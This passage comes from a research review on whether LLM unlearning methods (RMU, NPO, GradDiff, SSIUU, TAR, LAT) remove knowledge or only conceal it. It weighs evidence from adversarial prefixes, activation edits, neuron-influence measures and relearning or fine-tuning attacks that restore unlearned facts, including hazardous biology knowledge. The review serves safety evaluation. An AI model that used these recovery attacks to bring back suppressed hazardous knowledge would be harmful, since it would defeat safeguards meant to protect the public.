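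These results also undermine Dingeto's classification, which counts a method as erasure only if no prompt brings the knowledge back. The prefix in *An Adversarial Perspective* is a prompt, and it raised RMU's score from 29.9% to 53.9% and NPO's from 29.5% to 46.0% without changing the weights. By Dingeto's criterion, both methods therefore conceal the knowledge.

Dang and colleagues' prefix results alone would lead to the opposite verdict on RMU, since their best prefix gained 3 points, even though both teams attacked Zephyr-7B with the same kind of search. This criterion depends on whether anyone has found a good prompt yet, so it can show that knowledge is concealed but not that it is gone. It also excludes activation edits, which, like prompts, need no weight update. If those counted, RMU would fail in both sets of experiments.

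### Neurons that suppress the answer

If unlearning builds a guard, it should be possible to find it inside the network. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, look for it by measuring how much each neuron pushes the forgotten answer up or down. For a neuron with activation h, and a probability P that the model gives to the answer, they compute

$$A = h \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial h}$$

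The neuron supports the answer when A is positive and suppresses it when A is negative. If unlearning erases knowledge, the positive influences should shrink, whereas new negative influences should grow if it conceals knowledge.

Yang and colleagues used several standard methods to make Llama-3.2-3B unlearn facts about celebrities. With most of the methods, neurons' negative influences on the knowledge grew more than their positive influences shrank. They call the new neurons that suppress the knowledge "spurious unlearning neurons" and argue that the neurons holding the knowledge stay intact.

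The measure is more reliable as evidence of concealment than of removal. The gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P, so if unlearning cuts P to a hundredth, every influence shrinks about a hundredfold, even if the neurons that store the fact are unchanged. A fall in positive influence therefore doesn't show removal. Growth in negative influence is better evidence of concealment because it occurs despite this shrinkage. The shrinkage could be greater in a hardened model, where training usually lowers P further.

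Yang and colleagues also propose a remedy, SSIUU, which adds a penalty to GradDiff whenever the negative influences change from one training step to the next. To test it, they retrained each unlearned model on 10% or 30% of the forget set and asked it about the remaining facts. In a separate test, they retrained the models on 1,000 ordinary instructions.

| Accuracy on forgotten facts after retraining (%) | 10% of forget set | 30% of forget set | Ordinary instructions |
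|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 68.4 | 73.3 | 16.7 |
| GradDiff | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 |

SSIUU did much better than GradDiff, the method it builds on, which supports the idea that retraining undoes suppressors. But NPO did nearly as well without SSIUU's penalty. All the models scored 0% before retraining, although training was set to stop at 33%, the score expected from guessing. Perhaps the researchers tested each model only on questions it had got wrong. If so, a model with no knowledge left could gain some points by guessing differently, and only scores well above 33% would be clear evidence of recovery.

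The test sets also appear to be very small. GA's score in the first column, 68.42%, matches 13 correct answers out of 19, so a single answer may change a score by about 5 points. The gap between SSIUU and NPO is therefore too small to mean much. On a second model, Qwen-2.5-3B, SSIUU scored 4.8% and 29.4% after the two forget-set attacks, while NPO scored 23.3% and 47.9%.

### Relearning some facts and testing others

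Deeb and Roger also retrain the model on some forgotten facts and test it on the rest, but they take more care to make the facts independent. If knowing the dates of 600 events doesn't help anyone guess the date of another, fine-tuning on the 600 can't teach the model that date and can only undo whatever was hiding it.

The evaluation used four datasets. Years contains historical dates, and two others adapt MMLU and WMDP to reduce the overlap between questions. The fourth, Random Birthdays, pairs invented names with random years of birth, so the model first had to be fine-tuned on it. Each dataset had five parts of 157 facts each. After all five parts were unlearned from Llama-3-8B, the attacker fine-tuned the model on four and tested it on the fifth. Unlearning used plain text and the attack used multiple-choice questions, so an unlearning method couldn't pass by suppressing the facts in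 only one format.

Deeb and Roger summarise the outcome as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was above 88% for all three methods tested: GradDiff, RMU and training on random wrong answers. This measure slightly overstates the attack's success because it doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing, but most of the knowledge was still there even after correcting for that. For example, if the original model scored 60%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8% after the attack, which is 79% of the original's margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

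Deeb and Roger tested whether these methods would have removed more knowledge if they hadn't also had to preserve general ability. They weakened RMU's retain loss until accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, but retraining still restored much of the forgotten material, so RMU could severely damage the model without deleting the facts it targeted.

They also checked that the test can detect knowledge known to be present. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then froze those layers and made the model unlearn some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, although the facts had to be intact in the frozen layers. Retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%. The model had also been trained to keep answering questions about similar people, so it had to hide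 particular birthdays instead of the whole topic. This should have made them harder to recover.

Dang and colleagues ran an even stricter version of this test, though for another purpose. They fine-tuned unlearned models only on cyber text, and accuracy on biology recovered too. Cyber text contains no virology, so the fine-tuning restored access to knowledge the models still had.

A failure to recover facts is harder to interpret, because they may still be in the weights. Deeb and Roger point out that if a model hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. Qian and colleagues' Layered Unlearning deliberately does this in part, by building several inhibitors. Adversarial training could have the same effect by accident, if it responds to each broken inhibitor by adding narrower ones.

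Some hardened models may also resist relearning because fine-tuning damages them. A model trained with Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), but without its initial unlearning stage, resisted relearning even though the knowledge had been neither removed nor concealed. Resistance to relearning therefore does not by itself show that knowledge has been removed.

Deeb and Roger didn't test TAR because its own paper had shown weaknesses against low-rank adapters. They did test RepNoise, which is also meant to resist fine-tuning but is trained without an adversary. Retraining the RepNoise model reached the same accuracy as retraining the original model, after an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths. The search mattered, and a hardened model that survived a single fixed attack might not survive a similar search.

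### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

These failures would not be ambiguous if researchers could run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model recovered the knowledge no faster and no more fully than the other model learned it, there would be little reason to think the unlearned model had retained any of it.

Random Birthdays allows an unlearned model to be compared with one that never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the birthdays and trained it on four of the dataset's five parts. Its best score on the fifth was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected by chance, perhaps because they kept the best result from several learning rates and epochs. This makes 31.2% a fairer target than 25% for any unlearned model that goes through the same attack.

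GradDiff and training on wrong answers came close to that target, with recovery rates below 35%. If the original model scored near 100% on the birthdays, a 35% recovery rate would mean an accuracy of about 35%. These two methods had only concealed pretrained facts, but they may have come close to removing fine-tuned ones. RMU's recovery rate stayed high.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, in a way that is easy to reverse, though they tested only one such dataset. If they're right, this limits what TOFU can show, because the tested model learned about the benchmark's fictional authors through fine-tuning, and that knowledge would be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Because the authors are fictional, it is easy to make a comparison model that never trained on them. A comparison model for hazardous biology is harder to make, because it would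 need pretraining on text with that material filtered out, and ideally the same architecture and the same remaining data as the unlearned model.

Testing whether a model ever trained on a particular document is different from testing what it knows. Yuan and colleagues' hardened models did badly on MUSE's privacy score, which suggests that training on the news articles had left a trace. Deeb and Roger note that, in general, such a trace doesn't show whether the model knows a given fact, and that many documents may contain the same fact.

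### Which tests covered hardened models

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary unlearned models. The table lists the adversarially trained models that each kind of test has covered in the studies discussed here.

| Test | Ordinary models | Adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, logit lens and Dingeto's readout | RMU, NPO | None |
| Removing directions from activations | RMU, NPO, RMU with random noise | None |
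| Adding an optimised shift to activations | RMU, GradDiff and others | RMU+LAT, TAR |
| Measuring the influence of neurons | GA, GradDiff, NPO, RMU | None |
| Relearning some facts and testing others | GA, GradDiff, NPO, RMU | GA, NPO and RMU with SAM |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | RMU, NPO and others | NPO with SAM, RMU+LAT, TAR |
| Same relearning attack on a never-trained model | GradDiff, RMU, wrong answers | None |

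The evidence for concealment is strongest for sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), the only adversarial method here that was tested on unseen facts. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, models unlearned using NPO with SAM regained about 92% of the original model's accuracy on dates that the attacker hadn't retrained them on, almost the same as with plain NPO.

The design of RMU-LAT is evidence against removal. Like ordinary RMU, it updates the MLP weights in only three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers and leaves the other 29 unchanged. Unless those three layers held all of the model's hazardous biology knowledge, RMU-LAT can't have deleted all of it. Attack results also suggest that the knowledge remains. Relearning restored about as many points with LAT as without it in the original study, and Che and colleagues' best tampering attack brought RMU+LAT back to 64%.

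TAR is harder to judge. The same benchmark recovered only 36% from it, which could mean either that the knowledge was removed or that the model breaks when fine-tuned. Removing directions from TAR's activations would help to distinguish these explanations, because that test involves no fine-tuning.

Evidence is most limited for latent adversarial unlearning (LAU). Yuan and colleagues tested their hardened models only with suffix attacks, so their results don't show whether the weights still hold the knowledge. To test this, someone could take an NPO model and an LAU counterpart that scores equally on plain questions, compute and remove each model's own directions, and compare how much knowledge returns. If LAU mainly strengthens a shared mechanism for concealing knowledge, both models should recover about the same amount. A much smaller recovery in the LAU model would be some evidence of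 removal, provided that relearning on separate facts also restored less.
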